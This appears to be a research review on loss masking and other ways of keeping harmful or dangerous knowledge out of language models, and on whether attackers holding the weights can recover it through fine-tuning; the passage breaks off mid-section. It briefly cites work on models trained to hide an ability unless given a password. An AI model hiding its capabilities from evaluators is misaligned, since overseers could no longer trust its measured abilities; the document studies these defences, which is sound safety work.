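# Latent capability after context-only exposure to harmful text: evidence from probing and fine-tuning recovery

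## Text that a model reads but is not trained to predict

In context-only exposure, a language model reads a passage during training but is not trained to predict any of the words in it. Researchers have tried this on text that a developer wants a model to know about but not to write, such as abuse, copyrighted prose or technical knowledge with dangerous uses. Developers usually leave such text out of the training data. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, argue that a model trained without toxic text is worse at recognising it and at handling harmful requests. Context-only exposure is an attempt to avoid this problem.

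A model may hold information in its weights (the millions or billions of numbers set during training) that never appears in its answers. If text that a model reads but is not trained to predict leaves such information in the weights, anyone with a copy of them might be able to recover it with a little more training.

### The loss and the mask

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, using only the tokens that came before. The loss at that position measures how poor the prediction was:

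$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the actual next token and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Training adds up these losses, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the total, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

Loss masking changes one thing in this procedure. Each token gets a weight $m_i$ of either 0 or 1, and training minimises

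$$L = \sum_i m_i \, \ell_i$$

Where $m_i$ is 0, the total loss excludes that token's loss, so nothing pushes the model to give the token a higher probability at that position. The model still reads the token when predicting what follows. *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) traces the method to Llama 2, whose developers wanted it to learn to answer questions without also learning to write them.

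More recent work masks single marker tokens. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special token in front of hazardous sentences and exclude that token from the loss, so that the model can react to the marker but never learns to produce it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) does the same with an invented word, and compares the result with a model trained the same way but without the mask. After both were fine-tuned on risky advice, the masked model was markedly safer, for reasons that remain poorly understood. This result may not extend to masking a passage full of facts, which is very different from a single marker.

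*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles that each token plays in ordinary training. The token is first a target that the model has to predict, and then context that the model reads when it predicts later tokens. When a token is masked, the model still reads it as context but is not trained to predict it.

They show, using deliberately damaged text, that masking the loss on a token is very different from deleting the token. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with wrong words that a language model had picked as plausible continuations, and measured how much worse the trained model became at predicting clean text. Masking the loss at exactly the damaged positions recovered none of the lost performance. It made the result slightly worse on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and made no real difference on the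 newer SmolLM2. When they instead kept every loss and added a signal to the input at the same positions, marking those words as unreliable for later predictions, they recovered about 40% of the lost performance on both models. The mask also removed about a tenth of the training targets, which may account for some of its poor results. The experiment used wrong words, so it bears on harmful knowledge only by analogy.

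### One sentence under five treatments

Suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about baking bread and is otherwise normal. Baking is then the forget domain, and everything else is the retain domain. Somewhere in the training data is a family memoir with this sentence, in which a classifier has marked the words in bold:

> My aunt's starter survived because she **fed it equal parts flour and water daily**, so there was always bread in the house.

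The developer has five options.

| Treatment | What the model sees | What counts toward the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | The whole sentence | Every word |
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except those in bold |
| Token removal | The sentence with a placeholder for each bold token | Every word except those in bold |
| Document filtering | Nothing, since the memoir is not in the data | Nothing |
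| Normal training, then unlearning | The whole sentence, then further training meant to suppress baking | Every word at first, then a separate unlearning objective |

Normal training on all the data produces the unfiltered baseline, against which researchers measure the other four.

With masking, the model still sees the feeding instructions when it learns to predict the end of the sentence, "so there was always bread in the house", and it can lower its loss by using them. With removal, it has to predict the same words without the instructions. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and describe the choice as a trade-off between keeping the context coherent and completely removing the unwanted tokens.

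Document filtering is the least selective of the five methods, since it removes the harmless text in a document along with the harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to keep a model from learning biology that serves as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge. The stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

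Filters and masks also miss some text, and even small misses can matter. Rathi and Radford note that users could get basic French out of GPT-2, although its training data consisted of English documents with occasional scraps of French. Their own token classifier reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.89 out of 1 on web text. If a model still shows some knowledge of a masked topic, such as baking, it may have learned it from words that the classifier failed to mark. Any test of masking on real data has this problem to some degree.

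Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, line up with a random vector on forget-domain text and stay the same on other text. This may only hide the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier group's warning that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of capabilities that remain in the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, may have the same problem, because it changes what the model outputs and does not aim to remove what it knows.

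### Recognising, using and producing

A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show in normal use but that small changes to its weights or inputs bring out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that two models can score the same before fine-tuning even though one has a latent capability and the other would have to learn it from scratch. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. To study how well this can be done, they trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, so they knew in advance which ability was hidden.

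It also matters which ability is meant. In the baking example, a model can *recognise* the domain if it can tell that the marked words are about baking. It can *use* the knowledge if, given the sentence, it can answer a question about how much flour the starter needs. It can *produce* the knowledge if it can answer that question without the sentence.

Experiments can separate a model's ability to use a passage from the knowledge in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models on the questions with the abstract (open-book) and without it (closed-book). Models trained on filtered data, which had little of this knowledge of their own, did well when they had the abstract to read. Success at using a passage is therefore weak evidence of what the weights contain. So is success at recognising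 a subject, since a model could learn to tell baking from other subjects without remembering any recipes. Concerns about latent capability are mostly about what a model can produce. The distinction between recognising and producing also applies to toxic text, although what the model produces there is a style rather than a fact. A content-moderation model, for example, needs to be able to recognise insults but not to write them.

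### Two instruments

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations without changing the model. The researcher collects activations for many labelled examples (say, tokens about medicine and tokens about other things) and fits one weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. If the probe then does well on new examples, the activations carry that information in an easily readable form. Probes can detect information that a model has not yet expressed. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict which outside capabilities a user's request called for, before the model had generated any of its answer. The probes got all three labels right for 94% of 920 requests. A good probe score does not show that the model uses the information, and it is much stronger evidence that the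 model can recognise something than that it can produce it.

Fine-tuning recovery tests production more directly. The researcher trains the model further on forget-domain text and counts the steps or tokens until it reaches parity, meaning that it matches the unfiltered baseline on that domain. Comparisons of this kind depend on the settings, so Rathi and Radford chose, separately for each model, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that reached parity in the fewest steps. The reasoning behind the test is that waking up a dormant ability should take less training than teaching a new one. Donoway and colleagues turn this into a quantity. They take the model's loss on each new example just before it learns from that example, subtract the average loss that the finished model reaches on unseen examples, and add up the differences:

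$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right]$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is now a whole input, $y_i$ is its correct answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights just before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ is the final weights. The total, called excess description length, measures how much reusable information the fine-tuning put into the model.

*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure, reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information in a single example are often enough for it to reach a large share of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. We would therefore expect a latent capability to recover quickly, although a model can also learn quickly for other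 reasons.

### Where the masked model falls

The effect of reading forget-domain text can be tested by comparing three models of the same design. One is trained normally on all the data, one on filtered documents, and one on all the data with the training loss masked on forget-domain tokens. Filter errors aside, the filtered model saw no forget-domain text, so it would have to learn the subject largely from scratch. Retraining on the subject shows whether the masked model is closer to the filtered model or the unfiltered one. If it needs about as much retraining as the filtered model, reading the text left little that an attacker could exploit. If it needs far less, reading the text left some capability that an attacker could recover. The masked model could also fall between the other two, or resemble one in what it recognises and the other in what it produces.

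Rathi and Radford made this comparison directly, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. There are few other direct tests. Much of the remaining evidence comes from models that underwent filtering or unlearning but not masking, so it applies only by analogy.

Researchers differ on what a model learns from text it reads but is not trained to predict. Wang and colleagues hold that masking lets a model learn to understand and recognise high-risk text without learning to write it. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a masked model develops "non-trivial contextual representations" of the tokens it reads, since the losses on later words still shape how it processes them, and that knowledge might be usable after some retraining. O'Brien and colleagues, who studied filtering rather than masking, suspect that filtering is better at keeping out precise facts, which come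 from a small subset of documents, than at preventing tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. If they are right, the effect of masking may also depend on the kind of content.

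## The view that masking teaches understanding without generation

Wang and colleagues take the most hopeful view of context-only exposure. They offer their method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), as an alternative both to filtering and to the common practice of training on everything and suppressing the bad behaviour later. Attackers have often got past such suppression, and Wang and colleagues would rather the model never learned the behaviour.

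### Two losses for risky tokens

The argument rests on where the pressure to learn comes from. Imagine a forum thread in which one person posts an insult and another replies, "That was uncalled for." A model that has to predict the reply will do better if it has registered that the earlier post was an insult. It can get this benefit without ever giving the insult a high probability. SLUNG therefore keeps the insult in view, trains the model normally on the reply, and changes the loss only on the insult:

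$$L = \sum_i \big[ (1 - r_i)\, \ell_i - r_i\, f_i \big]$$

As before, $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on a token. The label $r_i$, usually from a classifier, is 1 if the token is risky to generate and 0 if not. Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss, and risky tokens get a replacement set by $f_i$, which can be anything that does not reward the model for producing them.

Wang and colleagues tried two replacements. In the masked variant $f_i = 0$, which is plain loss masking. In the unlikelihood variant,

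$$f_i = \log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the risky token, so the model pays a penalty when that probability is high. The penalty is about 0.7 when the probability is one half and about 0.01 when it is one in a hundred. The push against the token fades in the same way. A language model first computes a raw score for each candidate token and then turns the scores into probabilities, and the slope of the penalty with respect to the risky token's score is just $p$, its current probability. Once a token is already unlikely, the penalty hardly affects it.

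Masking does not train a model against producing the masked words. If a model already tends to write a certain slur, masking leaves that tendency unchanged, apart from side effects of training on the surrounding words.

The wrong-word experiments of Yuan and colleagues support the idea that a model learns from words it only reads. One GPT-2 model read plausible wrong words as context but was trained to predict the original ones, while another read the originals and was trained to predict the wrong words. The model that only read the wrong words did worse than the one that only predicted them on 95.1% of 19,531 held-out passages. When the wrong words were random, the model that only read them did better on 99.6% of passages, so the effect depends heavily on which words the model reads. These results are evidence that reading alone can change a model a good deal, but they do not show that the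 change amounts to understanding.

### Toxic Reddit posts

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment on OLMo 1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters. They repeated the last 1,020 steps of training, about 4 billion tokens, from checkpoint 737 of 738. They kept the original settings but replaced some of the documents with Reddit posts from March to December 2023. They used only posts that failed the toxicity filter for Dolma, OLMo's training data, so the model had probably seen little text like them.

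The Reddit documents came to about 212 million tokens, or roughly 5% of the stream. Much of this text was harmless. A classifier gave every sentence a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the researchers sorted the tokens into three bands: not toxic (a score below 0.0001), possibly toxic, and definitely toxic (above 0.99). Only about a sixth of the tokens fell into the top band. The five models differed in what they did with each band:

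| Model | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo 1B) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Normal loss | Absent | Absent |
| Toxic baseline | Normal loss | Normal loss | Normal loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Normal loss | Masked | Masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Normal loss | Normal loss | Penalised |

Unlikelihood training treats the middle band as ordinary text because penalising it made the model slightly worse. Many of those sentences are presumably harmless, and penalising harmless text does more damage than masking it. The low-risk baseline is the closest model here to a filtered one. It also tests whether any gain comes from training on toxic text or just from training on more Reddit text.

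To measure generation, the researchers gave each model 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing whether a model continues them in a toxic way. The models always chose the most probable next token, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated the continuations. To measure understanding, the researchers used a linear probe on the model's last-layer activations to separate toxic from non-toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. They trained each probe on 8,000 comments and tested it on 2,000 new ones. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. They averaged the scores of three probes per model and trained each kind of model three times, with different data orders and Reddit posts.

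The toxic baseline wrote significantly more toxic text than any other model. The control wrote the least but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Harmless Reddit sentences did not help the low-risk baseline recognise toxicity, so familiarity with Reddit does not explain the gains. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than the toxic baseline did.

It is a little surprising that the masked and unlikelihood models beat a model that had trained on every toxic word. The choice of layer may help explain this. In a standard transformer, the last layer's output at each position is used only to predict the next token. Training the toxic baseline shapes that output partly to predict toxic words, while the masked model's training shapes it only where the next word is low-risk. This includes the point where a toxic sentence ends and a harmless one begins, where it helps to know that the previous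 sentence was toxic. The unlikelihood model also gets a fairly direct signal of toxicity, since its loss penalises sentences that a toxicity classifier flagged. The paper tests neither explanation.

None of this seems to have hurt the models' handling of ordinary language much. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) was 10.82 or 10.83 on unseen Dolma text for every retrained model. On harmless Reddit text, the masked model did best at 17.14, compared with 17.19 for the low-risk baseline and 17.41 for the toxic baseline. The unlikelihood model scored 17.91, probably because its penalty also affected harmless writing that resembles the toxic posts. The control, which had none of the new Reddit data, scored 18.78.

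Wang and colleagues then varied the amount of toxic Reddit data from 20 million to 320 million tokens, in shorter runs of 1 billion tokens. More toxic data improved recognition in both the toxic baseline and the masked model. The masked model's own toxicity also rose, though much less than the baseline's. This rise matters for latent capability because the masked model was never trained to produce the words in flagged sentences. The classifier may have missed some toxic sentences, or the harmless parts of hostile threads may carry some of the tone. The model may also have learned something from the text it saw only as context. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and with one run per setting, some of the rise could be noise.

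The advantage also persisted after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. After one pass over 150,000 ordinary instruction examples, every model recognised toxicity better, and no other model beat the SLUNG models on both measures.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, provide independent evidence that training on toxic text improves recognition of it. They trained OLMo 1B from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, that ranged from none to 25%. They fitted a toxicity probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. On average, the probes were between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one. This gain is small, but the 25% model also had more heads that were especially good at detecting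 toxicity.

Their explanation is that a rare concept has to share space with others inside the model. They measured the overlap between one feature's direction $v_i$ and its closest neighbour as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

and found, in a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, that a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen more of it should represent it more distinctly.

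These models were trained to predict every word of the 4chan text, though, and they wrote more toxic text as its share of the training data grew. Li and colleagues countered this with steering, which shifted the activations away from toxicity while the model was writing. With steering, models that had seen a moderate amount of 4chan wrote less toxic text than models that had seen none. Steering is a serious alternative to masking for a company that runs its own model, but it is less useful to a developer who releases the weights, since anyone who has them can leave the steering out.

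### Invented authors

Wang and colleagues also tried SLUNG on facts. They used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about fictional authors, so OLMo 1B could have had no prior knowledge of them. They fine-tuned the model on the answers alone for three passes and treated the authors' names as the risky tokens. This was meant to imitate copyright, where a developer might want a model to know about a work without reproducing it.

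One of the invented authors, Roshni Rahman, writes chick lit about women's issues. During training, the masked model read "Roshni Rahman" with no loss on those words and had to predict the rest of the sentence as usual. When the researchers asked what Rahman is best known for, the model named the genre correctly but called the author "she" instead of using the name. The researchers counted how often each model produced any invented author's first or last name, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether the answers were correct.

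| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, untouched | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Masking lowered the share of fully correct answers by about 7 percentage points compared with direct training, and it nearly eliminated the names from the model's output. This is a good result for the problem Wang and colleagues had in mind. A model can learn facts about a name that it rarely writes, and the unlikelihood penalty adds little to the mask's effect.

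The TOFU experiment does not show that a model learns masked facts, because it masked the authors' names rather than the facts about them. The model was still trained to predict the genre, book titles and family background as usual, so its ability to repeat them is unsurprising. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge would instead mask the facts and train on the harmless words around them. Researchers could test this with TOFU by masking the genre and titles, leaving the names unmasked, and then asking the model what each author writes.

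Even for names, a model can pass the test by copying, because the question already contains the author's name in the examples the paper prints. Wang and colleagues attribute the untouched model's 57.5% to copying. The masked model's low score therefore shows mainly that it stopped repeating names from the question. A better test of whether the name is in the weights would be to describe an author's life and ask who it was, but the paper does not report that test separately.

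It is also unclear why the masked model used names far less often than it had before fine-tuning, since a loss of zero on a name pushes its probability neither up nor down. The change must have come from training on the unmasked words. Many TOFU answers contain unmasked words like "her" and "his", and the model probably learned to use these where a name would have gone. If so, the result depends on the text containing a harmless substitute, and no pronoun could replace, for example, the feeding instructions for a sourdough starter.

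### A nearly finished model and no attack

The toxicity study introduced its new data when OLMo 1B had almost finished training. If the model's checkpoints were evenly spaced, that data affected about 0.14% of the run. Wang and colleagues started late to save computing time, and they argue that their recognition gains are a lower bound on the gains from using SLUNG throughout training. That seems plausible for recognition, but the direction of the bias is much less clear for generation, since a model exposed to toxic text throughout training might also learn more of its style.

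The late start also limits what we can conclude from the generation scores. Dolma's filter had removed most toxic text but surely not all of it, so OLMo 1B may already have been able to generate some abuse. Training with masking added little to that ability. The scores don't show whether a model that has seen abusive text only as masked context can generate it. Testing that requires control over all of the training data, as Wang and colleagues note when they propose training from scratch as future work.

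Generation under ordinary prompts is also a weak test of a latent capability. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a toxic continuation that was always slightly less probable would not have affected the scores. Instruction tuning did change the weights, but it used ordinary data, which did not train the model to be more toxic.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether the masked model becomes toxic sooner than the low-risk baseline when both are fine-tuned on the same small amount of toxic text. They also left resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) to future work. These are significant gaps because one of their own objections to rival methods is that people who hold a model's weights can manipulate the signals that keep its behaviour in check. They may be right that SLUNG does better in this respect, but their experiments do not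 show it.

### Tests of the idea in 2026

No one seems to have repeated the toxicity study, but several later papers test parts of the argument. Rathi and Radford trained masked models from scratch, with medicine as the unwanted subject, and their results count against the claim that reading risky text helps a model respond to it properly. They taught their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders in place of the medical tokens refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered baseline, while the masked model, which had read those tokens, refused slightly fewer than the baseline. Neither refused noticeably more ordinary questions than the baseline did. If the models had needed to read medical text to learn which questions to refuse, the masked model should have refused more health questions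 than the placeholder model.

Rathi and Radford do not think this contradicts the work on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words it never trained on. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words used in a hostile way, so a model probably needs examples to recognise it. Their explanation seems right, and it means the best evidence for SLUNG may not carry over to technical knowledge. Their other tests also suggest this. Probes could pick out medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the masked model regained medical knowledge with less retraining than the model with placeholders.

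Lee and colleagues disagree with SLUNG, arguing that a model should learn to predict hazardous answers, behind a special marker, because it then refuses more precisely. They tested this on Qwen2.5-14B with 166 virology questions that a safe model should answer. The model refused 97 of them after ordinary refusal training and 33 after training that included the hazardous answers. They also varied how many of the hazardous answers were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a moderate correlation of 0.54.

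This is decent evidence that knowledge helps with refusal, but it does not show that the model has to learn to *produce* the hazardous answers, because there was no comparison with a model that read the same answers under a loss mask. The approach also deliberately keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model, and Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the weights. Even without such an attacker, a marker may not contain the behaviour very well. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour when the marker was absent.

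Researchers have tested a close relative of the unlikelihood variant with a fine-tuning attack. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which held 20% of all tokens, and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. This pushes much harder on unlikely tokens than the unlikelihood penalty does, because the slope on a token's raw score is $1 - p$ rather than $p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the slope is 0.99 instead of 0.01.

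They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model. At about a billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 0.23 million after replacing medical tokens with a placeholder. It took 2.09 million after filtering plus gradient ascent, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the advantage was only threefold. Performance on general text fell very little.

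The gap was narrower on medical exam questions, where the suppressed model and the placeholder model reached the same score after enough fine-tuning. Suppression that started later in training was harder to undo, although in the 521-million-parameter model, starting early kept about 85% of the benefit and did less damage to general knowledge and biology.

This result does not show that SLUNG works, because Glarou and Jaggi did not train a model with SLUNG's unlikelihood loss or check whether suppression helped their models recognise medical text. It does make it more plausible that an active penalty can slow an attacker down, but not that the masked variant can, since that variant applies no penalty.

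## The view that masked text still leaves usable knowledge in the weights

The less hopeful view of masking starts from Rathi and Radford's concern that a masked model may build internal representations of material it is not supposed to know. A short calculation shows where these representations could come from.

### How the signal gets past the mask

A transformer computes a hidden state at each position in a text, layer by layer. This state is a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and each layer can use attention to draw on the states at earlier positions. Let $h_j$ be the state at position $j$ in any layer below the last. The model uses $h_j$ to predict the next token, $j+1$, and can also use it, through attention, to predict later tokens.

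Training relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to some number in the model says how much the loss would change if that number changed slightly. For the masked loss $L = \sum_i m_i \, \ell_i$, the gradient at $h_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = m_{j+1}\frac{\partial \ell_{j+1}}{\partial h_j} + \sum_{i > j+1} m_i \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_j}$$

The term with $m_{j+1}$ comes from predicting the next token, and the sum comes from all the tokens after that, through attention. The mask on token $j$ itself, $m_j$, does not appear. Masking a harmful token removes a signal one position earlier, where the model would have predicted that token. At the harmful token's own position, the model still gets a signal from every later token that counts toward the loss.

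For example, the sentence "Feed the starter flour and water daily so it rises" has ten tokens, one per word, and a mask covers tokens 4 to 7.

| Position | Token read | Next token | Direct signal | Signal through attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed | the | Yes | From "starter", "so", "it", "rises" |
| 2 | the | starter | Yes | From "so", "it", "rises" |
| 3 | starter | **flour** | No | From "so", "it", "rises" |
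| 4 | **flour** | **and** | No | From "so", "it", "rises" |
| 5 | **and** | **water** | No | From "so", "it", "rises" |
| 6 | **water** | **daily** | No | From "so", "it", "rises" |
| 7 | **daily** | so | Yes | From "it", "rises" |
| 8 | so | it | Yes | From "rises" |
| 9 | it | rises | Yes | None |
| 10 | rises | (end) | No | None |

The state over "daily" directly predicts the harmless word "so". The states over "flour", "and" and "water" get a training signal only through attention. "Starter" is harmless, but its state also gets no direct signal because the next word is masked. Under normal training, the state over "flour" would get signals from all six words after it, but here it gets them from only three. No attention follows the last layer, so the states at positions 3 to 6 get no gradient there.

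A model trained with placeholders gets signals at the same positions, but its input there contains only placeholders, so it learns nothing about flour from this sentence.

In their SLUNG paper, Wang and colleagues say their method teaches understanding because of this same path through attention. Both sides therefore agree on the mechanism but disagree about how much content it can carry.

### What the mask withholds

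Let $z_v$ be the raw score that the model turns into a probability for token $v$. For one unmasked prediction, the gradient on that score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = x_i]$$

where $p_v$ is the token's current probability and the last term is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all the others. Training moves scores against the gradient. It raises the score of the actual next token in proportion to $1 - p_v$ and lowers every other score in proportion to $p_v$. At a masked position the mask multiplies all of this by zero, and no score moves.

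A word that is never an unmasked target therefore gets only downward pushes. If the word has a probability of one in a million, each push has a size of only one millionth, whereas a single appearance as a target would produce an upward push of almost 1. In raw size, one occurrence that the classifier missed can cancel about a million downward pushes.

Most words are still targets in some text, though. "Flour", for example, also appears in harmless sentences about mills and dusty kitchens. Rathi and Radford built a classifier that reads the context on both sides of a token, partly because a word like "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security. A masked model can therefore usually still write "flour", but it has not been trained to write it after "Feed the starter".

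This also affects how to measure a masked model. Rathi and Radford warn that raw loss on medical text is somewhat "privileged" by masking, because the mask acts directly on that loss. A masked model may predict medical text badly but still have learned something about medicine in another form, so they also tested their largest models on exam questions and free-form answers.

Reading and writing are less separate in some models. A model uses a vector for each token it reads and a vector for each token it can write, and the score $z_v$ measures how well the final hidden state matches the writing vector. If the two sets of vectors are separate, learning to read "flour" changes only its reading vector. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vector for both, so learning to read "flour" also changes when the model will write it. Suppose sentences about flour and rice call for similar processing,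 so training moves the two vectors closer together. Any state that raises the score of "rice" will then raise the score of "flour" a little, even though "flour" was never a target. Training also pushes the score of "flour" down through the same vector, so it is hard to predict which effect is larger.

### Documents with nothing left to predict

If a developer masks every token in a document, every $m_i$ is zero, so the loss and its gradient are zero whatever the weights are. The model learns nothing from the document, just as if the developer had filtered it out, but training uses more compute. The exception in practice is when developers pack several documents into one training window, as they often do, and attention can cross the boundaries. The next document's words then supply a training signal.

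The same holds for a masked passage at the end of a document, with nothing after it to predict. How much a model can learn from masked text therefore depends on what comes after it.

Most masked medical passages in Rathi and Radford's training data probably had harmless words somewhere after them. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. Even in the documents that a separate classifier flagged as medical, only half of the tokens counted as medical. A corpus of dense technical protocols would have fewer harmless words, so masking it should leave less usable knowledge in the weights.

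The length of the masked stretches also matters. If a developer masks only scattered keywords, an unmasked word follows almost every keyword, so almost every keyword gets a direct signal. Rathi and Radford tried to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter". Only the last token of such a phrase gets a direct signal.

### Whether hidden states prepare for later words

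The signal through attention might have little effect in practice. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why hidden states often contain information about words several positions ahead. One explanation is pre-caching, in which the model computes information that doesn't help predict the next word but will help predict a later one. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the model computes only what helps predict the next word, which happens to help with later words too.

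They separated the two with myopic training, which blocks all gradients from later losses to earlier states. A myopic model can still use earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to improve predictions of later words.

They first tried an artificial task in which preparation clearly pays. The model read a stream of random numbers $x_n$ and had to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

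where $z_n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Most of the time the model just repeats the current number, but occasionally it needs the sines of the previous ten. With $p = 0.01$, there is about a 90% chance that a given sine is never needed. The normally trained model computed it anyway and reached a scaled error of 0.096. The myopic model scored 1.10, hardly better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

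The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that could not look at earlier positions reached 5.33. Most of the benefit of context thus came from breadcrumbs. In the Pythia family of open models, however, the contribution of pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

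Wu and colleagues did not mask any losses, so applying their results here takes some care. Myopic training keeps the direct signal and blocks the one through attention, whereas masking a long passage does the reverse. The GPT-2 result shows that the signal through attention adds little when the direct signal is also present, but not how much it can do alone. Still, if ordinary models learn most of the features that later tokens use while learning to predict the next word, a masked model should end up with poorer representations of harmful text than an unfiltered one. The trend in Pythia suggests that this protection may weaken as models grow.

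Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, study a setting closer to masked training. In one of their tasks, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated whichever tokens had most often followed the token "A" in the first half. Random tokens can't be predicted, so only the losses on the second half could train the model to track which tokens came after an "A". The model learned this with normal training, but myopic models could not learn the task.

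They also trained a model on move lists from the board game Othello and used linear probes to see how well it tracked each square. It best tracked the squares that affected the next legal moves, but it also tracked irrelevant squares better than chance. To find out why, they split the gradient at each position into three parts: the direct signal, the signal through later predictions, and a remainder that comes from other positions because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. For irrelevant squares, the direct signal contributed nothing measurable. Later predictions contributed a little (a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale), and the shared weights contributed more (2.93 to 9.91).

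In the masked sentence, the state over "water" likewise loses only the direct part. But in Othello, the largest contribution came from moments when the same square did matter. The model learned to track the square then, and the same weights kept tracking it when it was irrelevant. Masked knowledge can benefit from this only if it also helps predict unmasked text. A model can therefore apply grammar or general chemistry to a masked passage, but it gets no such help with a fact that appears only under the mask and has no bearing on any unmasked word.

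The kind of text also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's internal computations reveal about tokens it has not yet produced. The computations mostly held information about the next few tokens when the text was sentences from an artificial grammar, but held considerable information about much later tokens when it was path-finding problems. By analogy, a model's computations over a long masked passage may get more useful training when the text after it works through the passage's consequences than when that text moves on to something else.

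### Inferring what the training text never states

Rathi and Radford cite three papers on out-of-context reasoning to support their concern. In this kind of reasoning, a model answers a prompt using information from its training data that is not in the prompt.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. When a prompt asked for Pangolin's reply to an English question, the model could answer in German. The models succeeded only when the training data included many paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better. With one fixed wording per chatbot, accuracy was about zero.

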